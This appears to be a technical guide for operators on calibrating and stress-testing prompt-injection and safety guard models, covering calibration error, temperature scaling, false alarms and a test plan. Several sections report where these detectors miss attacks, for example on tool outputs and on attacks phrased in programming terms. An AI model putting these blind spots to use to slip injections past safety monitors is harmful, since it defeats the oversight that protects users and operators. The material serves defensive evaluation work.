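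On prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 0.144, and the original Llama Guard had the highest, 0.285. On responses, the averages ranged from 0.114 to 0.280. Each model's ECE also varied widely between benchmarks. WildGuard's was 0.044 on a set of 100 plainly harmful requests and 0.338 on OpenAI's moderation test set, so a low ECE on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low ECE on another. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from WildGuard and two Llama Guard models had a confidence above 90%.

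Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones have similar problems. In Lek and colleagues' comparison of 13 guard models, Llama Guard 4 had an average ECE of 0.127, compared with 0.095 for its predecessor, Llama Guard 3.

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the 13. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two results serves as the logit. Lek and colleagues also had the same trained model predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" directly, and it classified texts less well that way. They give no calibration figures for that version, so it isn't clear how much of the better calibration comes from the new method. LLaDA-Guard did worse than Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation set, with an ECE of 0.160 compared with 0.071.

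Hu's test suite compares dedicated guard models with general-purpose language models told to act as moderators. Every model judged the same set of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. The six general models had an average confidence of 94% but were right only 74% of the time. On the six sets that suited the guards, the general models had an average ECE of 0.205, while the four guards ranged from 0.076 to 0.178. WildGuard and Aegis had trained on data that overlapped with two of the sets, which may have improved their results. Without the overlapping sets, the guards averaged 0.13. Although the guards were better calibrated, ShieldGemma missed 50% of the harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%, compared with an average of 18% for the general models.

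Hu also compared the general models' token probabilities with confidence scores from 1 to 10 that the same models wrote themselves. The written scores had a lower ECE for all six models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, for example, the ECE was 0.086 for the written score and 0.195 for the token probability. But the token probability was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones for all six models. This separation matters if the operator wants to send doubtful cases to a person.

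### What a low ECE can hide

An operator who picked a moderator by expected calibration error (ECE) alone could choose badly. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo 2 had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed the largest share of harmful items, 54%. Llama 3.1 wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items. ECE doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses, so operators need to count each separately.

A high expected calibration error (ECE) can mean that scores are too high or too low. Liu and colleagues report that on jailbreak prompts WildGuard had an F1, which combines precision and recall, of 0.928 but an ECE of 0.349. At that F1, at most about 13% of the verdicts can be wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 0.13 of the 0.349. If both figures describe the same verdicts, the rest must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. An operator who assumed that a high ECE always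 means overconfidence would correct WildGuard's scores in the wrong direction.

A pooled figure can also hide a large difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful prompts and 0.730 on harmless ones. It flagged nearly everything with high confidence, so it was usually right on harmful prompts and usually wrong on harmless ones. A test that used only harmful prompts would have made it look very well calibrated.

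Errors computed separately for each class can be misleading, though. The useless scanner from the first section, which gave every prompt a score of 0.20, was perfectly calibrated on a batch with 20% jailbreaks, but its error on the jailbreaks alone was 0.80. A large error on jailbreaks can therefore mean that the scanner separates the classes poorly, even if its scores are well calibrated overall.

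Rare, confident misses are easy to overlook because they barely change the ECE. Biswas (2026) proves in *Confidently Wrong* that *m* confidently missed attacks in a batch of *N* texts can add at most *m*/*N* to the ECE. Ten such misses among 10,000 prompts would add at most 0.001, even though the scanner labeled each attack safe with near certainty.

Biswas found that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 over a whole test set but 0.907 over the attacks alone. The set contained 60 documents with a hidden harmful instruction and 778 clean documents. Because attacks made up only 7% of the set, even scores of 0 for all of them could have added only about 0.07 to the overall ECE. With a threshold of 0.004, the classifier still caught 78% of the attacks, while flagging 14.5% of the clean documents. But an operator who read a score of 0.01 as a 1% chance of an attack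 would have been badly misled.

Counting overconfident errors, as Lek and colleagues do, avoids some of this. They divide the count by all test items, which gives 11% for the hundred prompts in the first section. An operator who wants to know how far to trust a confident verdict should divide by the number of confident verdicts instead. Eighty of the hundred prompts had a confidence above 90%, so about 14% of those verdicts were wrong. It also helps to count false alarms and missed attacks separately.

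The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is another measure that penalises confident errors heavily. For each prompt, it takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability the scanner gave the true label, and it averages the results. A probability of 0.97 for the true label gives a penalty of 0.03, a probability of 0.03 gives 3.5, and a probability of 0.0001 gives 9.2. In the results from Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard have nearly the same ECE, 0.127 and 0.126, but their NLLs are 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4 was probably wrong more often at extreme confidence, which the ECE doesn't show.

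### Temperature scaling

If a scanner is consistently overconfident, the operator can often correct its scores without retraining it. *Temperature scaling* uses the same temperature setting as Meta's code for Prompt Guard, except that the operator chooses its value, *T*, from labelled data. With *z* as the logit, the new score is:

p = sigmoid(z / T)

An overconfident scanner needs a temperature *T* above 1, which pulls every score towards 0.5. Temperature scaling became standard after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was the simplest method tested and often the most effective.

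Many scanners return only a probability *p*, but the operator can recover the logit as z = log(p / (1 − p)). A score of 0.97 has a logit of 3.48. Dividing that by *T* = 3 gives 1.16, which converts back to a score of about 0.76.

| Original score | Score at T = 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 |

Scores above 0.5 stay above 0.5, so a verdict based on that cut-off doesn't change. The order of the prompts also stays the same, and so does the AUROC. (With three or more labels, the top label for each prompt still stays the same, but the order of the prompts can change.)

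Any other threshold has to change with the scores. An operator who blocked prompts at 0.9 before scaling would need to block at 0.68 afterward to catch the same ones. If the threshold stayed at 0.9, the system would block only prompts that originally scored above 0.9986, so most of the blocking would stop without warning.

The operator finds *T* by trying a range of values on labelled prompts and keeping the one with the lowest NLL, then measures the ECE on different prompts. In the example with an ECE of 0.11, a temperature of 2 would turn 0.95 into 0.81 and 0.70 into 0.60. If every result had its group's average confidence, the ECE would fall to about 0.03. It would not reach zero, because the more confident group needs a higher temperature than the other.

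In *From Detection to Decision*, a study of prompt-injection detectors at eBay, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) fitted *T* on 2,000 labelled examples. If a model returned only probabilities, they first limited these to between 0.0000001 and 0.9999999, because a score of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit. A scanner that rounds to two decimals shows both 0.996 and 0.99999 as 1.00, and the conversion then treats both as near-certainty. Operators should get unrounded scores if they can.

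Temperature scaling improved calibration in most published tests, but by very different amounts. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a single temperature cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.043 to 0.015 for a guard that was already fairly well calibrated. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were overconfident and that scaling reduced their ECE. Training the models to handle changes in wording worked as well or better, but few operators can retrain a vendor's model.

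Hu fitted a temperature for each general model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It ended at about 0.05 or less for five of the six models, but Llama 3.1, which started at 0.368, was still at 0.118. The scaled token probabilities had a lower ECE than the unscaled written numbers for every model except OLMo 2, so they are generally the better choice for an operator who has labelled data and access to token probabilities.

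Liu and colleagues got much smaller gains when they fitted the temperature on a different kind of data. They fitted it on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming wording, and then applied it to the other benchmarks. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell from 0.144 to 0.140, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 0.161. The average for MD-Judge, which judges only responses, rose from 0.114 to 0.145.

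The researchers then fitted the temperature on just 100 examples from the training data of WildGuardMix, one of the benchmarks, and tested it on that benchmark's prompts. This lowered the original Llama Guard's ECE from 0.286 to 0.199, whereas the temperature from XSTest had lowered it only to 0.260. An operator will probably get better calibration from 100 labelled prompts from its own product than from several hundred from a public set.

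### What rescaling cannot repair

Temperature scaling cannot recover attacks that a scanner misses at a threshold of 0.5, because no temperature can lift a score from below 0.5 to above it. Lan and colleagues tested the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on 47,611 texts, 88% of them attacks. At that threshold, the model missed 39,119 of the 41,981 attacks and gave the missed ones an average score of 0.011. Scaling raised that average to 0.287 and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.821 to 0.571, but the model still missed exactly the same attacks. The scaled scores are still far from reliable, and the test set has a much higher share of attacks than ordinary traffic.

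A better NLL doesn't guarantee a better ECE either. When the same study used GPT-5.5 as a judge that writes its own probability, scaling improved its NLL from 0.664 to 0.550 but worsened its ECE from 0.221 to 0.269. Lan and colleagues had fitted the temperature to minimise NLL on separate data, which doesn't ensure a lower ECE on the test set. They also tested Jev, a commercial model trained by its developer to give calibrated probabilities. Its ECE on this mix was 0.541, barely better than that of the scaled Prompt Guard 2. Operators therefore can't rely on a vendor's claim of calibrated scores without testing the model on their own prompts.

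Some scanners give scores that are almost all 0 or 1, which rescaling can do little to improve. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The reasoning has nearly always settled the verdict by then, and 99.8% of the guard's scores were at 0 or 1. If a right verdict and a wrong one both have a score of 1, any formula that uses only the score will give them the same new score.

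A single temperature also can't correct a scanner that leans towards one verdict. *Platt scaling* adds a second fitted number, a shift *b*:

p = sigmoid(a × z + b)

As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, temperature scaling is the special case in which *b* is 0. If a scanner scores nearly all prompts too high, a negative *b* lowers all the scores, and some verdicts change from "jailbreak" to "harmless". The order of the prompts stays the same as long as *a* is positive. Fitting both numbers requires more labelled data than fitting *a* alone, and the right value of *b* depends on the share of attacks in that data.

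### Calibrating without labelled data

An operator who has no labeled prompts can try *contextual calibration* to estimate and correct a scanner's bias toward "safe" or "unsafe". The operator sends a text with no content, such as a single space, and records the probabilities of the two categories. For each real prompt, the operator divides the two probabilities by those for the blank text and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is equivalent to Platt scaling with *a* = 1 and a shift that comes from the blank text instead of from labels.

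Liu and colleagues found that the original Llama Guard gives a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe. One way to correct for this is to divide a prompt's scores by the blank prompt's scores. If a real prompt gets 0.60 for "safe" and 0.40 for "unsafe", dividing gives 0.60 / 0.755 = 0.79 and 0.40 / 0.245 = 1.63. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives an unsafe score of 0.67, so the verdict changes from safe to unsafe, which would not happen with temperature scaling. The corrected scanner flags every prompt whose original unsafe score is above the blank prompt's 0.245.

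That rule works poorly for a model that correctly gives a blank prompt a very high probability of being safe. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the rule labels any prompt with an unsafe score above 0.005 as "unsafe" and turns a score of 0.02 into 0.80. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts rose from 0.144 to 0.241. The average fell by between 0.002 and 0.029 for the other five models that judge prompts.

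Even those averages overstate how well the method would work in most products, because two of the seven prompt benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, where pushing scores towards "unsafe" is unlikely to make the error worse. ToxicChat is closer to ordinary traffic. It consists of prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demonstration, and 87% of them are harmless. On ToxicChat, contextual calibration made four of the six models worse, with Llama Guard 3's error rising from 0.145 to 0.217. On WildGuardMix, where 44% of the prompts are harmful, the method did about as well as a temperature fitted on 100 labelled examples.

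In a newer test, Pham and colleagues gave their own small guard model inputs in formats it had not seen in training, such as logs of an AI agent's actions. Without calibration, the average ECE was about 0.30. Temperature scaling, fitted on data in the familiar formats, reduced it to 0.185, and contextual calibration reduced it to 0.153. The F1 score hardly changed.

*Batch calibration* estimates a model's bias towards one label from a batch of real, unlabelled prompts instead of a blank text. It treats the model's average tendency across the batch as bias to remove, which makes little sense if nearly all the prompts really are harmless. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for all six models.

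An operator without labels is therefore probably better off labelling 100 prompts than relying on either method. If that is impossible, for example because privacy rules forbid staff to read the prompts, it is still worth checking what score the scanner gives an empty message. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one of the two Aegis guards gave an empty message an attack score of 0.7. A scanner that does this has a bias towards flagging that doesn't come from the content of the prompt.

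## Testing the scanner on unfamiliar prompts

A scanner whose scores were well calibrated on last month's traffic can become unreliable as soon as the traffic changes. The product might add a language, start accepting uploaded files or attract a new kind of customer, and the scanner then receives text unlike anything in its training data. It still returns a category and a score for every text, and the score is often high.

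### Why unfamiliar text can get a confident score

A classifier divides all its probability among its labels. Suppose a scanner with the labels "harmless" and "jailbreak" receives a page of sensor readings. Neither label fits well, but the two probabilities still add up to 1. The softmax uses only the difference between the logits. Logits of 2 for jailbreak and −1.5 for harmless therefore give a jailbreak score of 0.97, and so do logits of −8 and −11.5. The very low logits might mean that the text resembles neither class, but the operator can't tell this from the score.

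A classifier can also learn to separate attacks from harmless prompts without learning what a prompt is for. If most attacks in the training data mention system prompts and few harmless prompts do, those words are enough. Shire and Kim could check this in the simplest detector they trained, which adds up weights for single words and word pairs. The words that pushed a prompt most strongly towards "injection" included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". A request for help writing a system prompt that *resists* hijacking scored 0.85.

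*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) shows how relying on such cues can make a classifier perform worse. Akinrele and Gowda added hand-written flags for suspicious phrases to a similar word-weighting classifier. The flags raised its macro-F1 (the F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes) from 0.60 to 0.64 on familiar data, but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.62 on a test whose harmless prompts contained attack-like wording.

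A classifier can also learn to recognise where a text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets, several of which contained only attacks or only harmless text. In those datasets, any feature that identified the source, such as the layout of an e-mail, also revealed the label. A classifier tested on new texts from the same datasets had an AUROC of 0.997. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn from training and tested the classifier on it, the AUROC was 0.912. These classifiers use a language model's internal signals, so the size of the drop may differ for scanners that work on text alone, but any classifier trained on such a mix could learn to rely on the source of a text.

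Scores can also grow with distance from the training data. For example, if a classifier's logit starts at −3 and rises by 2 for every suspicious word, two such words give a score of 0.73 and three give 0.95. A security manual with eight would score 0.999998, even if no training text had more than three, because the formula doesn't lower the score for unfamiliar text. A neural network built from linear pieces behaves the same way far enough from its training data. Many guard models rescale their internal values, which limits the effect, so surface cues probably explain more of their confident errors than distance does.

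These problems also occur in other models. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern about confident errors on new data to a 2013 paper on adversarial changes to inputs and to the 2017 calibration study that made temperature scaling standard. Later work on language models found a similar problem. Faulkner and colleagues cite a study in which estimates of whether an answer was correct carried over to new models but became less well calibrated when the data changed. Models can also be underconfident, as WildGuard was on jailbreak prompts, where its verdicts were mostly correct.

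### Harmless questions about security

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure both missed attacks and false alarms when prompts change. They trained three detectors: the word-weighting model and two neural classifiers, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa. They also ran four published models without retraining. Two, from Protect AI and a project called DeBERTa-PI, are designed to detect prompt injection. The other two, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, are designed for broader safety purposes.

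The main test has 3,918 prompts from the same sources as the training data. A separate stress set contains 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. Of these, 872 come from three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. The other 600 were written for the set to sound like attacks, but don't try to manipulate anything. The table gives results at a threshold of 0.5, or at the model's default.

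| Detector | F1 on the main test | Harmless prompts flagged, public collections | Harmless prompts flagged, purpose-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| Protect AI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

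The prompts in the main test are familiar only to the top three detectors, so their F1 scores aren't directly comparable with the others'. All three did very well on that test but flagged between a third and a half of the harmless prompts from public collections. Mislabelled prompts can't explain much of this, because a second annotator who didn't know the original labels agreed with them on whether a prompt was harmless in 199 of 200 cases. Protect AI's model did far better on the public prompts but still flagged 41% of the purpose-written ones.

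Changing the threshold did not solve the problem for the detectors Shire and Kim had trained. They tried thresholds across the whole range from 0 to 1, and none met both of their targets: an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test, and false alarms on no more than 10% of the public harmless prompts. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-weighting model.

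In one DeBERTa training run, 62.8% of the harmless stress prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, leaving only about 5% in between. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the highest-scoring harmless prompts would also let through many attacks. Temperature scaling didn't help either. DeBERTa's expected calibration error on familiar data was already only 0.011, so an operator who had checked nothing else would have had no warning of these false alarms.

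The best threshold also depended on chance. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation prompts. The five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. They led to similar error rates because so few prompts score in the middle of the scale. After an operator retrains a model, the old threshold may therefore no longer suit it.

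The form of a harmless prompt strongly affected whether DeBERTa flagged it. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role, and 24.7% of the rest. It flagged 38% of the whole stress set in its original form. When Shire and Kim reformatted harmless stress prompts, it flagged 72% of those wrapped as JSON (a common data format), 80% of those surrounded by other text and 92% of those that followed an official-looking prefix.

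The type of error depended on the subject of the prompt. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language, but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming terms. It also wrongly flagged 25% of harmless legal texts, although that figure varied widely between training runs. Averaging the four subjects into one score would hide both problems.

Every prompt in PIDS-Bench is a single message in English. The false-positive rates on the stress set apply most directly to products such as developer tools and security courses, where people ask this kind of question every day.

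### When the scanner reads tool outputs

An AI agent uses software tools to search e-mail, look up orders or make payments, and its scanner has to read whatever those tools return. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on tool outputs from two simulated environments. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline.

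Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task, with no attacks present and no language model involved, to get outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks from existing benchmarks in the data, replayed the same calls and labelled every output that changed as an injection. The labels therefore don't depend on human annotators or a model's judgement.

False alarm rates on harmless outputs ranged from 0% to 93%. One detector, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change. The second version of Protect AI's model flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of e-mails, but 30% of AgentDojo's outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. Because one flagged output can stop a whole task, this model would have blocked 69% of the AgentDojo tasks, though none involved anything malicious.

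The table shows five of the detectors. "Caught" is the share of injections detected when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless text in the same test. BIPIA is an older benchmark of e-mails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
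| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The detectors' rankings by false alarms were mostly similar in the two agent environments, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their rankings by attacks caught were poorly correlated, at 0.28 between the two agent environments and 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA. An operator who picked the top detector on BIPIA would have chosen one of the worst for AgentDojo.

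Liu's best explanation for these results is the detectors' training data. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only inside short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying attacks from its training set and 55.8% of those carrying other attacks, so training on the attack text didn't help when the surrounding text was new. The Horizon-Labs detector, which was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, did best in both agent environments, even though Liu found no text from the three benchmarks in the training data checked.

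This makes some earlier test results less useful for choosing a scanner. In Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, PIGuard had an F1 of 0.86 on BIPIA e-mails. The harmless texts in that test came from a different collection, WildGuardMix, so a detector could have scored well by telling the two collections apart, as Fomin's classifiers did.

Simple changes to the input can prevent some false alarms. Removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs and keeping only the values cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no loss of detection at its default threshold. But at a threshold that allowed a false-positive rate of only 1%, PIGuard still detected just 3.0% of the injections in these outputs. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a tag for the text's source. Labelling τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-positive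 rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

Real tool outputs are messier than simulated ones, so the exact rates will differ in a live product. Liu also set each 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs as the test, which makes the detectors look better than they would in use, where an operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

### When the best detector depends on the test

Akinrele and Gowda compared types of detector instead of products, and found that the best type depended on the test set. They trained the detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets, then tested them on three unfamiliar sets. On familiar data, fine-tuned neural classifiers did best, with a macro-F1 of about 0.95. On an unfamiliar set that mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions, a neural classifier again did best, but scored only 0.75. On a set whose harmless prompts contained attack-like wording, the plain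 word-weighting model did best, with 0.81. On the third set, a larger public collection of injections, a hybrid model did best, with 0.73.

They also tested LLM Guard, which runs the same Protect AI model that Shire and Kim used. It nearly matched the best detector on the large injection collection, with a macro-F1 of 0.72, but scored only 0.45 on the set with attack-like harmless prompts. At a threshold allowing 1% false alarms on that set, it caught none of the attacks. A vendor and a critic could therefore both measure the same model correctly and publish opposite conclusions.

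The evidence that the ranking of detector types changes is stronger than the evidence for any one ranking. There were only 694 training prompts, so a different random split could change the results considerably. On the set with attack-like wording, DeBERTa's recall at a 5% false-alarm rate averaged 60% over three splits, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

### Rewording the same message

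Phrasing alone can make a text unfamiliar. In one example from *Guarding the Meaning*, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and another polite refusal 0.41. At a threshold of 0.5, only the first would be classified as safe.

The study used a language model to paraphrase chatbot responses and ran six guard models on the paraphrases. When a guard had confidently called the original response unsafe, with a safety score of 0.25 or less, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36 to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. When a guard had confidently called the original safe, this happened in less than 1% of cases for every model. Confident "unsafe" verdicts were therefore much less stable than confident "safe" ones.

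These rates call for some caution, partly because a group counts as reversed if even one paraphrase changes the verdict, which makes reversals more likely in larger groups. A small language model filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning, but it made mistakes, so some reversals may have been justified. The study also tested responses rather than users' prompts. Operators can still copy the test with little effort by rewording a sample of their own prompts and counting how many verdicts change.

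Training the guards to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the average reversal rate by 45% to 81%. The results were less consistent for styles that hadn't appeared in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard 3 model, reversals of "unsafe" verdicts fell from 58% to 37%, but reversals of "safe" verdicts rose from 6% to 10%.

### Prompt Guard 2 and the definition of an attack

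Meta changed how it trains Prompt Guard to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. The new method uses a quantity called *energy*, which in its standard form is calculated from all of a classifier's logits:

energy = −log(sum of exp(logit) over all labels)

Unlike the softmax, energy depends on the size of the logits as well as the difference between them. The logit pairs (4, 0.5) and (12, 8.5) both give the leading label a score of 0.97, but their energies are about −4 and −12. During training, Meta penalises the model when a harmless prompt gets a large negative energy. This reduces the benefit of raising the "benign" logit further on harmless prompts the model already classifies correctly, which Meta describes as overfitting. The finished scanner still returns an ordinary softmax score, so the operator gets no separate warning that a text is unfamiliar.

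Meta tested Prompt Guard 2 on a private set built from datasets it hadn't used in training. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 97.5%, up from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard. Meta credits the new training method, which it says makes known kinds of attack reliably get the highest scores even on unfamiliar data. These results show that the model ranks prompts better, but they don't show that its scores are accurate probabilities.

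Mozilla.ai's measurements in *Prompt Guard 2* are much more uneven. Recall was 0.97 on a set of attacks called gandalf, but F1 was only 0.24 on the deepset injection data. The false-positive rate was 3.2% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. According to Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two results are comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and test software, so the recall on gandalf and the F1 on deepset can't be compared directly. But an F1 of 0.24 is poor on any dataset with a reasonable number of attacks. Even if the scanner raised no false alarms, that F1 would mean it caught only about 13% of the attacks.

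This may be partly because Meta and the makers of the datasets define attacks differently. Meta found the old "injection" label "too broad to be useful" and counts a prompt as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Shire and Kim use a wider definition. They classify only 29% of the attacks in their collection as explicit overrides, and another 24% as using a false context without an override. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of the attacks in their main test, so many of the attacks it missed there may fall outside Meta's definition.

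Prompt Guard 2 missed 31% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Liu describes these attacks as explicit instructions addressed to the model, which is close to Meta's own definition, so most of the misses are probably real failures rather than the result of differing definitions.

An operator can separate the two kinds of miss by having reviewers relabel the missed prompts using the vendor's definition. Suppose the scanner misses 50 prompts, and reviewers find that 35 of them contain no attempt to override instructions. The other 15 are real misses, which a lower threshold or more training might fix. The vendor chose not to cover prompts like the 35, so an operator who wants to stop them needs a different scanner or another control rather than a new threshold.

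### What operators can do about it

Sometimes lowering the threshold is enough to catch unfamiliar attacks. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a scanner that missed all 60 prompts from one unfamiliar family of attacks at its default threshold of 0.25, giving them an average score of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.03, it caught all 60 and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts. The scanner had scored the attacks higher than the harmless prompts, but below the default threshold. That is easier to fix than the problem in PIDS-Bench, where harmless prompts and attacks both scored near the top of the scale. An operator would still need to test the new threshold on another unfamiliar family, because its attacks could score even lower.

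Fine-tuning on the product's own prompts can change the scores themselves. Meta recommends it for specialised subjects and for prompts with an unusual structure. The effect depends heavily on the choice of examples. Shire and Kim retrained DeBERTa with 419 extra harmless prompts resembling the purpose-written half of their stress set. The false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the purpose-written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. The pattern was similar for DistilBERT, and changing the number of extra prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference.

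An operator who had tested only on purpose-written prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. The extra training data should therefore come from real traffic, and the test data from a source not used in training. Shire and Kim didn't test whether training on prompts that matched the public collections would have closed the gap.

Another option is a separate detector that measures how unusual a text is, often using the *Mahalanobis distance*. The detector turns each text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, then measures how far it is from the average of familiar texts, relative to how much those texts normally vary. A gap of 2 counts as a distance of 4 in a direction where familiar texts typically vary by 0.5, but as only 0.5 where they vary by 4. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) used this distance to separate 1,050 unfamiliar prompts from 954 familiar ones and achieved an F1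 of 96.1%.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) describes two other methods. The first runs several guard models and keeps the highest score, in the hope that their scores will differ on unfamiliar text. This also keeps every false alarm any model raises. The second fine-tunes a language model on safe conversations and measures how badly it predicts each new conversation.

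Ganguly and colleagues use unusualness itself as the safety test. They train their system only on about 40,000 safe prompts, and it flags any prompt that differs too much from them as a potential threat. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of a set of offensive messages, the system also flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

The safe test prompts came from the same collections as the system's reference prompts, but the offensive messages came from somewhere else, so the system may partly have detected the source, as in Fomin's experiment. An unusual prompt also isn't necessarily harmful. A system with only English reference prompts would flag a customer's harmless message in Welsh as unusual, but might not flag a harmful request in plain, polite English. For most operators, a novelty score is more useful for identifying prompts whose main score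 deserves less trust than for detecting harm.

The last option is *abstention*, not acting on a verdict that is likely to be wrong. CorrectGuard, built by Faulkner and colleagues, supports this even if the guard returns only a yes or no. A separate model receives the text and the guard's decision, and estimates the probability that the decision is correct. They trained this model on 12 labelled datasets, tested it on a thirteenth, and repeated this until every dataset had been the test set.

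The best estimates came from a fine-tuned version of the language model Phi-4, which judged the decisions of gpt-oss-safeguard. Their expected calibration error was 0.206, too high for an operator to use them to calculate how often the guard was right. But they ranked decisions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.781, so an operator could have used them to choose which decisions to distrust first.

The three guards in the study would have had error rates of 33 to 44% if every decision had been accepted. The best models kept the error rate at 15% by accepting only the decisions with the highest estimates, which made up 37.5 to 52% of the total. The other 48 to 62.5% would need a stronger automated check or some other fallback. Faulkner and colleagues found these cut-offs using labelled test data, so an operator who can't label any live prompts can't confirm that the error rate stays at 15%.

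### A test plan

A useful test reports results separately for several groups of prompts, because an overall average can hide an important failure in one group. The groups should reflect the prompts the product receives now and those it will receive after the next planned change.

| Group | What to collect | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Harmless messages and labelled attacks in every language that users write in, including messages that mix two | False alarms and misses for each language |
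| Formats | The same harmless texts as a plain message, in the product's data format, inside a long document and as a tool output | Verdicts that change with the format |
| Topics | Real messages from each main area of use, especially code, law and other specialist subjects | False alarms and misses for each topic |
| Harmless security questions | Support requests, training material and questions about passwords, fraud, system prompts or the scanner itself | Share flagged, and share scoring 0.9 or more |
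| Rewordings | Several versions of the same harmless message, checked by a person for changes in meaning | Messages that get more than one verdict |

Testing in the users' languages matters even if the vendor calls its model multilingual. Meta tested both versions of Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages. The smaller version had an AUROC of 0.995 in English but 0.942 on the multilingual test, while the larger one dropped only from 0.998 to 0.995. An operator whose users write in any other language would have no published figure to rely on.

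For attacks, the operator can use existing labelled collections instead of writing new prompts. The operator should ask the vendor which collections the scanner was trained on and leave those out. If the vendor won't say, a collection published after the scanner's release is safer. When reviewers label the attacks, they should note separately whether each one meets the vendor's definition.

About 100 harmless prompts per group will reveal large problems, such as a scanner that flags 40 of them. If the scanner flags 3, the true rate could be from about 1% to 8%, so the operator needs more prompts before concluding that it does worse in one language than another. If it flags none of 300 prompts, the true rate is probably below 1%.

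The operator should run every prompt through the live configuration, including any step that splits long texts or removes formatting. Raising the threshold slightly may fix errors where harmless prompts score just above it. If harmless prompts score 0.97 alongside real attacks, the operator needs different training data, a cleaner input format or another scanner.

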